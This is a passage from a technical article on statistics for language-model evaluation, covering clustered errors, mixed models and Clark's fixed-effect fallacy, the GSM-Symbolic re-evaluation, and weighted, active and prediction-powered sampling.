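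Even so, run-to-run noise is not always the largest source of uncertainty, and an evaluator who reports only that noise has answered the fixed-set question. Wang argues that this is rarely the right question, except in cases like a driving theory test with published questions or a famous open problem that matters in itself. Wang therefore calls the intervals published with Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, incorrect because they reflect only the variation between runs. Ye also accepts the fixed-set target for comparing two models on the same published problems. By that standard, the Terminal-Bench intervals are correct for those tasks but too narrow for someone choosing a model for other command-line work, as most readers of the results probably are.

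The number of questions limits how small a difference a test can detect. Miller calculates that a test would need about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, under his assumptions about the spread of scores and with no run-to-run noise. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, and typical run-to-run noise, the smallest difference the test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten. The same formula gives about 6.6 points even with unlimited runs.

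### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. If a passage is hard to follow, the model is likely to do badly on all its questions. A second question about the same passage therefore adds less information about how the model would do on new passages than a question about a different passage.

Miller adapts a method from the social sciences called *clustered standard errors*. To calculate the variance, the evaluator takes each question's deviation from the overall mean score, adds up the deviations within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares and divides by n². When deviations within a group tend to have the same sign, the group's total is larger, which increases the variance. On real results from Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary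 one for DROP, 1.88 times for MGSM, which presents each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and 1.10 times for the reading test RACE-H.

This correction applies only to the population average. If the target is the average over the fixed set, the passages stay the same in every repeat and separate runs of the model are independent, so the grouping does not affect the uncertainty.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of grouping on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. When each test had 100 problems from 100 templates, the scores from different draws had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When it had ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The textbook formula for the increase in variance is

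1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of problems per group and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two problems in the same group. With m = 10 and Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ, the variance is 7.7 times as large, so the 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones.

Clustered methods need many groups to work well. Qiu counted how often various 95% intervals contained the average over the whole pool of problems. With ten templates, intervals computed as if the problems were independent contained it 51% of the time, and intervals computed by resampling whole templates contained it 85% of the time. In a similar test with SWE-bench tasks, all taken from a single code repository, intervals computed by resampling repositories never contained the average, because a single group gives no information about how groups differ. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other results, such as earlier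 models' scores on the same benchmark. This brought coverage on GSM-Symbolic to between 93% and 98%, though it worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

### When the population is a finite list

The formula predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times as large for the ten-template tests, but the measured ratio was about 3.5. The reason is that the 100-template tests used a large part of the 250 templates available, which made them more precise than the formula assumes. Survey statisticians handle this with a *finite-population correction*. If a population has N inputs and the evaluator draws n of them without repeats, the B/n term is multiplied by

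1 − n/N

The correction has almost no effect when n is a tiny fraction of N, so the evaluator needs the full population interval. If n equals N, the evaluator has tested the whole population, so the B term disappears and the population average is the fixed-set average. If the 16 prompts in the example had come from a bank of only 20, the margin for the average over the bank would be 6.6 points, compared with 4.9 for those 16 prompts alone and 11.0 for an unlimited supply.

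Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, treat the benchmark as the whole population. To save money, they run only some of its questions, using earlier models' results to choose informative ones. Their method gives intervals as narrow as those from a uniform random sample with up to five times as many questions. These intervals account for the benchmark's untested questions, but not for questions outside the benchmark. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) extends the calculation to a superpopulation by adding a second error, the difference between the benchmark's average and the superpopulation's.

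### What NIST's mixed models add and assume

In February 2026, NIST published a comparison of methods for the two targets, which Keller and colleagues call benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. They tested 22 models on GPQA Diamond, the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test.

The common method divides the standard deviation of the question results by √n. Keller and colleagues find that this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Running each question several times narrows the interval for generalized accuracy and allows a separate, much narrower one for benchmark accuracy. These methods use plain averages and need few assumptions.

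Keller and colleagues also propose *generalized linear mixed models*. These typically split the log-odds of a right answer into the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. The difficulty is a *random effect*, a term that treats the tested questions as draws from a wider population. The analyst usually assumes that these difficulties follow a normal distribution and estimates its spread from the data. On GPQA Diamond, this method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to the plain averages, but with narrower intervals. The researchers say that this depends on the statistical model being well specified. The added precision therefore relies on assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check by fitting the model.

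Mixed models also estimate the between-question and within-question variance. The tested language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin task, answers to the same question were more consistent, but performance varied more between questions. Rerunning questions would therefore improve the precision of a population estimate more on the fallacy task than on the penguin task.

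For comparisons, a mixed model must also let the effect vary across inputs. In the 16-prompt example, an analyst might include a random effect for each prompt's difficulty but assume that the gap between the two models is the same on every prompt. The difficulties then cancel out in the comparison, and the analysis gives a margin of about 5 points instead of the 11 needed for a claim about new prompts. A reader could mistake this for a population analysis because the output includes a random effect for prompts, but the margin applies only to the fixed set of 16.

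That assumption often fails. *EVA-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of voice agents, tested whether differences between models changed from one scenario to another. They did in all 22 combinations of domain and metric, and this variation accounted for 4% to 18% of the total variance in scores. In the 16-prompt example, the variation in effects more than doubles the margin, even though it is only about 4% of the variance of single runs.

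Leaving out a random effect can also make an interval too wide. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The first analysis included a random effect for each subject but none for each question, and the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from Miller's paired method. With two models and one score per question, a mixed model and the paired method are equivalent, so the paired calculation is a useful check on a more complicated analysis.

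### Small tests

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the approximation is poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations of tests with known success rates, the 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions, and smaller tests did worse. Clustered and paired versions of the formula also failed on small tests.

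The failure is most obvious when a model gets every question right. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, so 20 right answers out of 20 produce an interval from 100% to 100%. The *Wilson interval*, an older formula designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100% here. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either it or Bayesian methods for single scores on independent questions. Bayesian methods start from an assumed distribution of plausible values, called a prior, and update it with the data. For grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. The Bayesian methods had some advantage in the simulations, because the true success rates came from the same uniform distribution that the methods used as their prior. With other distributions, their coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the standard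 formula.

The UK AI Security Institute has built a more general Bayesian framework for evaluations with groups within groups, such as runs within questions and questions within subject areas. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The framework relies on *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate toward the average of similar groups, most strongly when the group has little data. The user must choose priors and check that they imply plausible results and that the fitting procedure has converged.

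One of their examples also shows how a statistical model can change the estimand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all the questions is about 78%, while the hierarchical model estimates overall performance at roughly 65%, midway between the two domains. The figures differ because the plain average weights each question equally and the hierarchical model weights each domain equally, which is a more accurate description than Luettgau and colleagues' claim that the plain average is an overestimate. The hierarchical model can also express uncertainty about further domains, but two domains give only one comparison for estimating how much domains differ, so the width of the resulting interval depends heavily on the prior.

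## Can test items stand for a whole kind of input?

Evaluators seldom have a complete list of possible inputs to sample from. For example, they write or collect some coding tasks and generalize to coding tasks as a whole. Psychologists have argued about this kind of generalization since the 1960s. Their test inputs are words, sentences and pictures, which they call *items* or *stimuli*.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, imagine two titles for the same brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. The usual statistical analysis supports only the first title, but almost any researcher would choose the second, because nobody cares about those six words for their own sake.

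### Clark's fallacy

In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark called this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A *fixed effect* is one that the analyst assumes is constant across experiments. The standard analysis treated the participants as a sample from a wider population but did not treat the words that way, as Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) recount in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*.

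In an invented example, people read nouns and verbs equally fast on average, but reading times differ from word to word with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds. An experimenter picks 10 nouns and 10 verbs at random and times 100 people reading all of them. By chance, the nouns will be easier or harder than the verbs, typically by 30 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 13.4 milliseconds. Participants also differ in how much faster they read one kind of word than the other, which adds a standard error of 4 milliseconds. For a claim about nouns and verbs in general, the standard error is therefore √(13.4² + 4²) = 14 milliseconds.

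The usual analysis calculates each participant's average noun–verb gap and accounts only for how much that gap varies between participants. The standard error is therefore 4 milliseconds, and a gap larger than 1.96 × 4 = 7.8 milliseconds counts as significant. That happens in about 58% of such experiments, even though nouns and verbs do not differ. With 400 participants, the standard error halves and the false alarm rate rises to about 77%. The twenty words really do differ, and the bigger experiment measures them more precisely, so its result is correct as a fixed-set average but wrong as a statement about nouns and verbs in general.

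Clark's remedy was to treat the words as random effects too. One of the statistics he proposed, min F′ (read "min F prime"), combines two simpler tests. F₁ is the squared ratio of the gap to its standard error across participants, and F₂ is the squared ratio of the gap to its standard error across words. Then

1/min F′ = 1/F₁ + 1/F₂

which amounts to adding the two variances, as in the calculation of the 14 milliseconds. If the experimenter observes a gap of 20 milliseconds, F₁ is 25, which looks overwhelming. But F₂ is only 2.2 and min F′ is 2.0, about half of what a significant result requires.

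Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to see how often each test gives a false alarm. In extreme cases, the false-alarm rates of F₁ and F₂ were at least ten times the intended rate. Min F′, by contrast, was very conservative when the items differed little, or when participants differed little in their response to the treatment. One reason is that trial-to-trial noise enters both F₁ and F₂, so min F′ counts it twice.

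Many psychologists compromised by calculating F₁ and F₂ separately and accepting a result if both were significant. Forster and Dickinson found that this does not keep false alarms down to the intended rate either. Each test allows for only one of the two sources of chance variation. If the standard error is 10 milliseconds across participants and 10 across words, both tests are significant when the gap exceeds 19.6 milliseconds. But the standard error from both sources together is 14.1, so chance alone produces a gap that large about 17% of the time.

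Forster and Dickinson suggested first testing whether the items vary, then choosing the main test based on the result. Clark had already rejected a similar idea as too risky, and Barr and colleagues agree with him. A small experiment can easily miss variation between items that is large enough to cause false alarms.

### Must the items be a random sample?

Wike and Church objected in 1976 that experimenters rarely draw their words at random, so a formula for random samples does not apply. They thought repeating an experiment with different materials was a better way to test whether a result generalizes. Clark defended his position in *Discussion of Wike and Church's comments* (1976). An obvious defence is that experimenters rarely draw their participants at random either, yet psychologists treat them as random.

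Westfall and colleagues use "random" in a weaker sense, in which items are random if other items could have served the experimenter's purpose just as well. By this definition, twenty photographs in a study of faces are random even if someone selected them carefully, whereas the items in a study of single-digit numbers that uses all ten digits are fixed because no others exist. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) similarly argue that there are far too many possible words and sentences to list, so the materials in most language studies must be a sample.

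This is a good reason to include the variation between items in the standard error, since other words the experimenter could have used might have given a different answer. But it does not show that the chosen words are typical. Someone who thinks up nouns by looking around the room will produce "chair" and "table" but not "justice", and treating those words as random widens the interval without moving its center. Wike and Church were therefore right that the formula cannot replace sampling, though the older analysis, which ignored the words, was worse. Their preference for repetition is also sound if each repetition uses new words, because the same twenty words would reproduce the same false alarm.

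Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, raised a different objection, that researchers had misunderstood Clark and often did not need his remedy. They argued that F₁ alone is the correct test if the experimenter matches the items across conditions (for example, by pairing each noun with a verb of the same length and frequency) or *counterbalances* them, so that every item appears in every condition. They agreed with Forster and Dickinson that significant results on two separate tests guarantee nothing.

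Running two models on the same prompts effectively counterbalances the prompts, so their difficulty cancels out, as in Miller's paired differences. Matching cancels out difficulty only to the extent that the matched features predict it. But neither method makes the effect the same on every item, so Raaijmakers and colleagues' conclusion about counterbalanced items extends to new items only if the effect varies little between items.

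### Letting the effect vary

Mixed models, which have largely replaced min F′, express this distinction with two types of random effect. Barr and colleagues illustrate them with a pet-food company that feeds two recipes to seven cats over four weeks. Some cats eat more than others whatever the recipe, and a *random intercept* for each cat accounts for this. Some cats also prefer one recipe to the other, and a *random slope* lets the effect of recipe on the amount eaten vary from cat to cat.

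If the analyst omits the random intercepts, differences in appetite between cats add noise, and the test becomes less likely to detect a real difference between the recipes. Appetite doesn't make either recipe look better, because a greedy cat eats more of both. Omitting the random slopes can instead lead the analyst to mistake a few strong preferences among the seven cats for a general result, even when cats in general like both recipes equally.

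Barr and colleagues simulated experiments in which the effect varied across participants or items, and found that models with only random intercepts can have "catastrophically high" false alarm rates. These models did worse than separate F₁ and F₂ tests. The analyst in the earlier example with 16 prompts made the same error by letting difficulty vary but not the effect, and got a margin of 5 points instead of 11.

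Barr and colleagues advise researchers who are testing a hypothesis to include every random slope that the design allows. A study comparing nouns with verbs cannot have a slope for each word, because no word is in both conditions, but a comparison of two models on the same prompts can have one for each prompt. In their simulations, including all the slopes only slightly reduced the chance of detecting a real effect, even when the effect did not actually vary. When the software cannot fit the full statistical model, they recommend simplifying it in other ways before dropping the slopes.

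### Twenty faces and three shapes

Brain-imaging researchers were slow to adopt these methods. Westfall and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen experiments that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. In 63, the researchers used several stimuli and clearly meant to generalize to others. Yet Westfall and colleagues knew of no such experiment whose analysis treated both participants and stimuli as random.

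The standard model assumes that a given participant's brain responds equally strongly to every stimulus in a category. They built a model that adds a separate random effect for each stimulus and used it to reanalyze several public datasets. In most of the datasets, the standard model's test statistics were 50% to 200% too high by comparison.

Their main example is the amygdala, a brain structure that responds strongly to emotional faces, according to hundreds of studies. The data came from 111 people who viewed 10 fearful faces, 10 angry faces and 3 geometric shapes. The table shows z, the estimated difference divided by its uncertainty. A z above about 2 is conventionally significant.

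| Comparison in the amygdala | z, stimuli fixed | z, stimuli random |
|---|---|---|
| Faces against shapes | 26 | 2.8 |
| Angry against fearful faces | 3.3 | 0.7 |

The estimated responses hardly changed, but their uncertainty became much larger. The evidence for a difference between faces and shapes, which had seemed beyond doubt, became moderate, and the evidence for a difference between angry and fearful faces disappeared. Of 100 regions covering the brain, 59 had shown a difference between faces and shapes at a threshold of z = 3, and only 2 still did. The number showing a difference between angry and fearful faces fell from 27 to none.

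The fusiform face area, a region named for its response to faces, had the largest face effect under the standard model, with a z of 31, but showed no significant difference once the stimuli were treated as random. Its response varies so much from one face to another that twenty faces and three shapes are too few to establish a general difference. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the region responds equally to faces and shapes. The new model may also understate the evidence for a difference, because everyone saw the stimuli in the same order. Westfall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent variation between stimuli could be an effect of their position in the sequence.

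A comparison within another task supports their explanation. In the language condition, nearly all participants heard the same 6 stories, and allowing for stimulus variation cut the average z by 45%. In the mathematics condition, the software chose problems for each participant from a pool of over 7,000, and the same adjustment cut the average z by 4%. When every participant gets entirely different stimuli, the standard analysis is correct, because the variation between participants already includes the variation between stimuli.

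### A hundred mathematics templates

The same dispute has arisen over language models, through a benchmark that Qiu later used to study grouped questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) randomly selected 100 questions from the test set of GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems. They turned each question into a template with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 new versions from each. This gave them 50 tests of 100 questions, which they ran on 25 models.

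They report that every model did worse on the new versions than on the original questions, although their results table shows drops for 22 of the 25 models and gains for the other three. They suggest that some models may have seen the original questions in training. They also hypothesize that language models do not reason logically but imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

To test the drops for significance, they checked whether the average of the 50 scores on the new tests differed from the original score. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, got 88% on the original questions and an average of 82.1% on the new tests, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Dividing that by √50 gives a standard error of about 0.5 points for the average, so the drop is more than 12 standard errors. This result is solid for a fixed set of questions. The model always gave its most likely answer,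 so it would score 88% again on a rerun of the original questions, and its average on new versions of these 100 questions is almost certainly lower.

But the 88% is a score on only 100 questions, one version from each template. It is 1.7 standard deviations above the average of the new tests. If the original wording had no special status, the original questions would be one more test of the same sort, and about one such test in 25 would score that high by chance. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) used the study to argue for better statistics, saying that the analysis must treat the original questions as a second dataset with its own uncertainty. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under those assumptions.

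They reply that, in their view of reasoning, a pupil who understands a problem can solve it whatever the characters are called, so chance should play almost no part in whether a true reasoner gets a version right. This reply defends only one of their two claims. If a model solves a problem about Sophie and fails the same problem about Liam, its answers depend on irrelevant details, and no significance test is needed to show this. The claim that models do worse on average on new versions does need a significance test, because it is about a population.

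### What the re-evaluation found

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment with 20 of the models, all with publicly available weights. Accuracy fell for 19 of them, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. When each model was tested separately, the drop was statistically significant for 8. After correcting for the number of tests, it was significant only for Phi-2, another small Microsoft model, whose accuracy fell from 60% to 39.7%.

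Their mixed model predicts the log-odds of a right answer from whether the question is an original or a new version, with a random intercept for each template. The intercept lets some templates be harder than others, but without a random slope, the model assumes that rewriting changes the log-odds by the same amount on every template. On its own, the model would have the weakness that Barr and colleagues describe.

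The next step, a *bootstrap*, supports the inference to new templates. Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the 100 they had, with repeats allowed, and kept all the questions belonging to each one. They fitted the mixed model to these questions and repeated the process 2,000 times. A draw may include some templates twice and omit others, so if rewriting lowers scores on only some templates, the estimated effect changes from draw to draw and the interval widens. Drawing single questions would not have captured this variation properly, because nearly every template would have been present in every draw. The researchers' first analysis, which used the mixed model's own standard errors, found significant drops for two more models.

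Mirzadeh and colleagues chose their 100 questions at random, so their sample represents a real population, the GSM8K test questions that someone could turn into templates in the same way. Extending the result to school mathematics in general would require further argument, and extending it to reasoning would require even more.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions tend to contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked for this and judged the change too small to matter. They found that Google's Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its equations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But over four equations, that difference adds up to about 2 points of accuracy, and the model lost only 3.4 points in the re-evaluation.

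When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant for 4 of the 8 models. They describe the numbers as accounting for significance in those cases, which is accurate but doesn't mean that the numbers explain the whole drop. For Gemma 2B, the odds of a right answer on a new version were 0.42 times the odds on an original before the adjustment and 0.49 times after it. The effect shrank only slightly, but enough to lose significance. For Phi-3.5-mini, the ratio went from 0.33 to 0.59, so the numbers may explain about half of the drop on the log-odds scale.

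### Testing the critique

The other 12 models may also have done worse on the new versions. Llama 3 8B, from Meta, fell by 7.6 points, and its instruction-tuned version fell by 7.1. Only the first drop was significant, although the two are almost the same size. The published results imply a standard error of about 3.5 points for many of the models. With that much uncertainty, a true drop of 5 points would reach significance only about 30% of the time. The re-evaluation's 100 templates are therefore too few to establish drops of this size for most individual models.

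The models all answered questions from the same 100 templates, so their results are not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence of a real fall than it looks. If each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, at least 19 out of 20 would fall only about once in 50,000 tries. But if the original questions in a dozen templates happened to have unusually convenient numbers, most of the models would do better on those originals and then appear to get worse on the new versions. As with the hundred participants who agreed about ten nouns and ten verbs, adding models makes the result more certain for these templates but adds little evidence about others.

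The two sets of measurements also disagree more than you would expect from the argument over significance. Mirzadeh and colleagues recorded a gain of 13.6 points for Llama 3 8B, but the re-evaluation found a loss of 7.6. For Gemma 7B, they recorded a loss of 24.4 points, and the re-evaluation found a loss of 0.3. Długosz and colleagues think the most likely cause is changes in the published model files, and that small differences in prompt format are another possibility. A standard error based on templates doesn't include variation from either source.

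Mirzadeh and colleagues found their largest effects when they added an irrelevant statement to each problem, such as a remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. The accuracy of Phi-3-mini fell from 85% to 18%, and that of OpenAI's o1-preview from 96% to 77%. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine these results in their critique, and chance in sampling 100 templates could not plausibly produce a 67-point drop.

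All of these models are old, because the original study dates from 2024 and the re-evaluation deliberately used the same models, except for OpenAI's four and one from Microsoft that the researchers could not run on their hardware. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 95% on the original questions and 94.9% on the new versions, so the drop was already negligible for one of the strongest models tested.

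## What can be concluded when the test inputs were chosen on purpose?

Mirzadeh and colleagues drew their 100 questions at random, but many evaluators deliberately choose inputs that are more difficult, dangerous or unusual than a random draw would give them. They often have a good reason, because a random test can miss rare failures. If a model fails in one ordinary conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 random conversations will probably contain no failures.

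If a computer drew the test inputs with known probabilities, the evaluator can use those probabilities to estimate the population average, even if some inputs were a hundred times more likely to be drawn than others. This calculation is impossible if someone picked or wrote the inputs by judgment, because nobody knows the probabilities.

### Weighting inputs by their chance of selection

Suppose a company has a log of 100,000 user prompts, 90,000 ordinary and 10,000 difficult, and wants to know how often its model fails across the whole log. An evaluator draws 100 prompts at random from each group and runs the model once on each prompt. The model fails on 1 ordinary prompt and 30 difficult ones.

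The raw failure rate of 31 out of 200, or 15.5%, is accurate for the test, but difficult prompts make up half of the test and only a tenth of the log. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by weighting each tested input by one divided by its probability of selection. An ordinary prompt had a 1 in 900 chance of selection, so it stands for 900 prompts in the log, while a difficult prompt had a 1 in 100 chance and stands for 100. With one ordinary failure and 30 difficult ones, the estimated number of failures in the log is 1 × 900 + 30 × 100 = 3,900, or 3.9% of its prompts.

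In general, if the population has N inputs, and input i has score yᵢ and probability πᵢ of selection, the estimate is

(1/N) × (sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the tested inputs)

Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is unbiased because each input adds yᵢ/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds yᵢ. This works for any probabilities as long as none of them is zero. If the evaluator leaves out every prompt in Welsh, those prompts have a probability of zero, and no weighting of the other prompts can correct for their absence.

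Deliberate selection can also make the estimate more precise. The variance of the weighted rate is

0.9² × (0.01 × 0.99)/100 + 0.1² × (0.30 × 0.70)/100

which gives a standard error of 1.0 point. With 200 prompts drawn at random from the whole log, the standard error would be √(0.039 × 0.961/200), or 1.4 points. A random test would need about 370 prompts to match the deliberate one.

About four fifths of the remaining variance comes from the ordinary prompts, even though failures on them are rare. One more failure on an ordinary prompt would raise the estimate by 0.9 points, compared with 0.1 for a difficult prompt, so the evaluator should not neglect the ordinary ones. A single failure in 100 is also a weak basis for a standard error, since the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%.

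The best split, called Neyman allocation, makes each group's share of the test proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its scores. Here that means 132 ordinary prompts and 68 difficult ones, which lowers the standard error slightly, to 0.96 points. In practice the evaluator has to guess the standard deviations before testing. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies an approximate version of the rule to language models and includes a proof that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping and any split, as long as every group contributes at least one randomly drawn input.

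A bad guess therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Suppose the "difficult" label is useless, and both groups fail 3.9% of the time. The weighted estimate is still right on average, but its standard error is 1.8 points, compared with 1.4 points for a plain random draw. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, likewise find that plain random sampling can do better when the selection probabilities come from a very bad predictor.

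Skalnes and Oberst mainly address another source of error. Many recent methods flip a separate weighted coin for each input, so the size of the test is itself random. If every prompt in the log has a 1 in 500 chance of selection, the evaluator expects 200 prompts but might get 220. If the model fails on all of them, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is an impossible 110%. They propose redrawing until the sample has exactly the intended size, with the coins adjusted beforehand so that each input keeps its intended probability. They show that in large samples this is never less precise than the coin flips. Another solution is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which gives 100% in this case. This is the Hájek estimator, which *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses in one of its methods for estimating the failure rates of language models for code. It has a small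 bias but a much smaller variance when the probabilities are very unequal.

Online platforms have the same problem as the company with the log, because content that breaks their rules is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a risk score from a machine-learning model to sample suspicious content more often, then corrects for this with weights. The score is used only for sampling and weighting. A language model labels whether each sampled item breaks the rules, and people have to keep checking those labels because the weights cannot correct labeling mistakes. The method estimates the share of *exposures* that are to rule-breaking content, so an item seen by a million people counts for more than one seen by ten.

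Weighting also works for outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a single query when such answers are too rare to find by rerunning the query. The method samples answers from a second model and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second. This estimates the expected score on one input, s(x), so an evaluator who wants a population average must still choose which queries to include and how to weight them.

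### When nobody knows how common the difficult prompts are

Now suppose the company has no log. It has one large collection of ordinary prompts and one of difficult prompts, and its staff think that difficult prompts make up somewhere between 1% and 20% of use. If d is that share, the failure rate is

(1 − d) × 1% + d × 30%

This is 1.3% if d is 1% and 6.8% if d is 20%, and sampling error widens that range by roughly 2 points at either end. Testing a hundred times as many prompts would nearly eliminate the sampling error, but the range from varying d would stay just as wide because the company does not know its target distribution.

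Which model is better can also depend on d. A second model that fails on 2% of ordinary prompts and 20% of difficult ones is worse than the first if d is below about 9% and better if d is above that. If one model did better on both kinds of prompt, the company could rank the two without knowing d.

Estimating d may take much less work than running more tests. If the company collects 1,000 random prompts from real use and sorts them by hand, without running the model on them, it can estimate d with a standard error of about 1 point. Using this estimate instead of an exact figure would raise the standard error of the failure rate only from 1.01 to 1.04 points when d is 10%. Survey statisticians call this a two-phase design, as *PPI is the Difference Estimator* explains. They use a large first sample for information that is easy to collect and a smaller second sample for the measurements that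 take more work.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to benchmarks. It weights each kind of question by its share of the questions in deployment divided by its share of the questions in the benchmark. This assumes that the model is equally accurate on a given kind of question in both places. In the log example, the random draw within each group justified that assumption. But a benchmark's difficult questions may be unlike the difficult questions users ask, and then the average would be wrong even with the correct weights. The paper derives the reweighted estimate mathematically, but its experiments test only the accuracy estimates for separate kinds of question.

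### Letting a program choose the questions

The evaluator with the log sorted prompts into two groups before testing any of them. In *active* evaluation, a program chooses each input using the results so far. It records each input's probability of being selected, so it can still estimate the average over the whole bank of inputs. *Prediction-powered* evaluation uses easily obtained predictions of the scores on every input, including the untested ones.

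The simplest prediction-powered method uses a random sample rather than a deliberately chosen one. Suppose a language model grades 10,000 transcripts and marks 6% as failures. People then grade a random 200 of those transcripts and find a failure rate 2 percentage points lower than the model found on the same 200. Subtracting 2 points from 6% gives an estimate of 4%. Even a badly biased grading model doesn't bias this estimate, because the human grades measure the model's bias. The estimate's precision depends on how much the model's errors vary from transcript to transcript.

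*PPI is the Difference Estimator* traces this method to survey statistics in the 1970s and warns about using it for comparisons. Suppose the grader overstates the old model's failures by 1 point and the new model's by 4. Subtracting one pooled correction from both scores leaves the estimated difference wrong by 3 points. More human grades will not reduce this error, so the evaluator has to correct each model's score separately.

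Wu and colleagues combine predictions with active selection. For a bank of N questions, their method works as follows:

1. Using earlier models' results, predict the probability p̂ⱼ that the new model will answer question j correctly.
2. Give each question a selection probability qⱼ. It is higher for questions whose outcome is hard to predict, or whose answer would most improve the other predictions. A small part of the total probability, 5% by default, is spread evenly so that every question has some chance.
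3. Draw a question, run the model on it, and record z = 1 for a right answer or z = 0 for a wrong one.
4. Calculate an estimate for this round: the average of all N predictions, plus (z − p̂ⱼ)/(N × qⱼ) for the drawn question.
5. Update the predictions and repeat until the budget runs out. The final estimate is the average of the rounds' estimates.

An invented bank of four questions shows why this works. The predictions average 0.625, but the model's true accuracy is 0.5.

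| Question | Prediction | True result | Selection probability | Round's estimate if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.625 + 0.1/0.8 = 0.750 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.625 + 0.1/0.8 = 0.750 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.625 − 0.5/1.6 = 0.3125 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.625 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.375 |

No single draw gives the true accuracy, but weighting the last column by the selection probabilities does, since 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.5. The raw share of right answers would average 0.4, because the program is more likely to choose question C. Worse predictions would usually spread the possible estimates out more, but their weighted average would still be 0.5. The predictions and probabilities can change after every round, as long as they depend only on earlier results.

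The savings depend on how informative the earlier results are. The fivefold saving came from complete records for about 2,200 earlier models. On GPQA, with no earlier results from that benchmark, the gain over random selection was at most 32%. These figures exclude the extra questions that Wu and colleagues used to tune the method on other models. The intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, but even at the smallest budgets their coverage was within a percentage point of the intended 95%.

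This method can draw the same question twice, which wastes part of the budget. In *Pro-Active Inference*, the same group and a fourth researcher remove each question after its first draw. They also changed the estimator, because forbidding repeats alone can bias the estimates and make the intervals miss the true value far too often. In tests on eight datasets, the new method usually beat an older one that goes through the inputs in a fixed order, but simpler methods, including plain random sampling, sometimes did better.

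*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator choose how strongly to rely on the predictions. A setting of 0 ignores them, and 1 applies the full adjustment. By the paper's rough calculation, the full adjustment improves precision if its correlation with the unadjusted estimate is above 0.5, and half the adjustment does so above 0.25. Below these levels, adjusting makes the estimate less precise. The experiments used image classifiers and models of tabular data, not language models.

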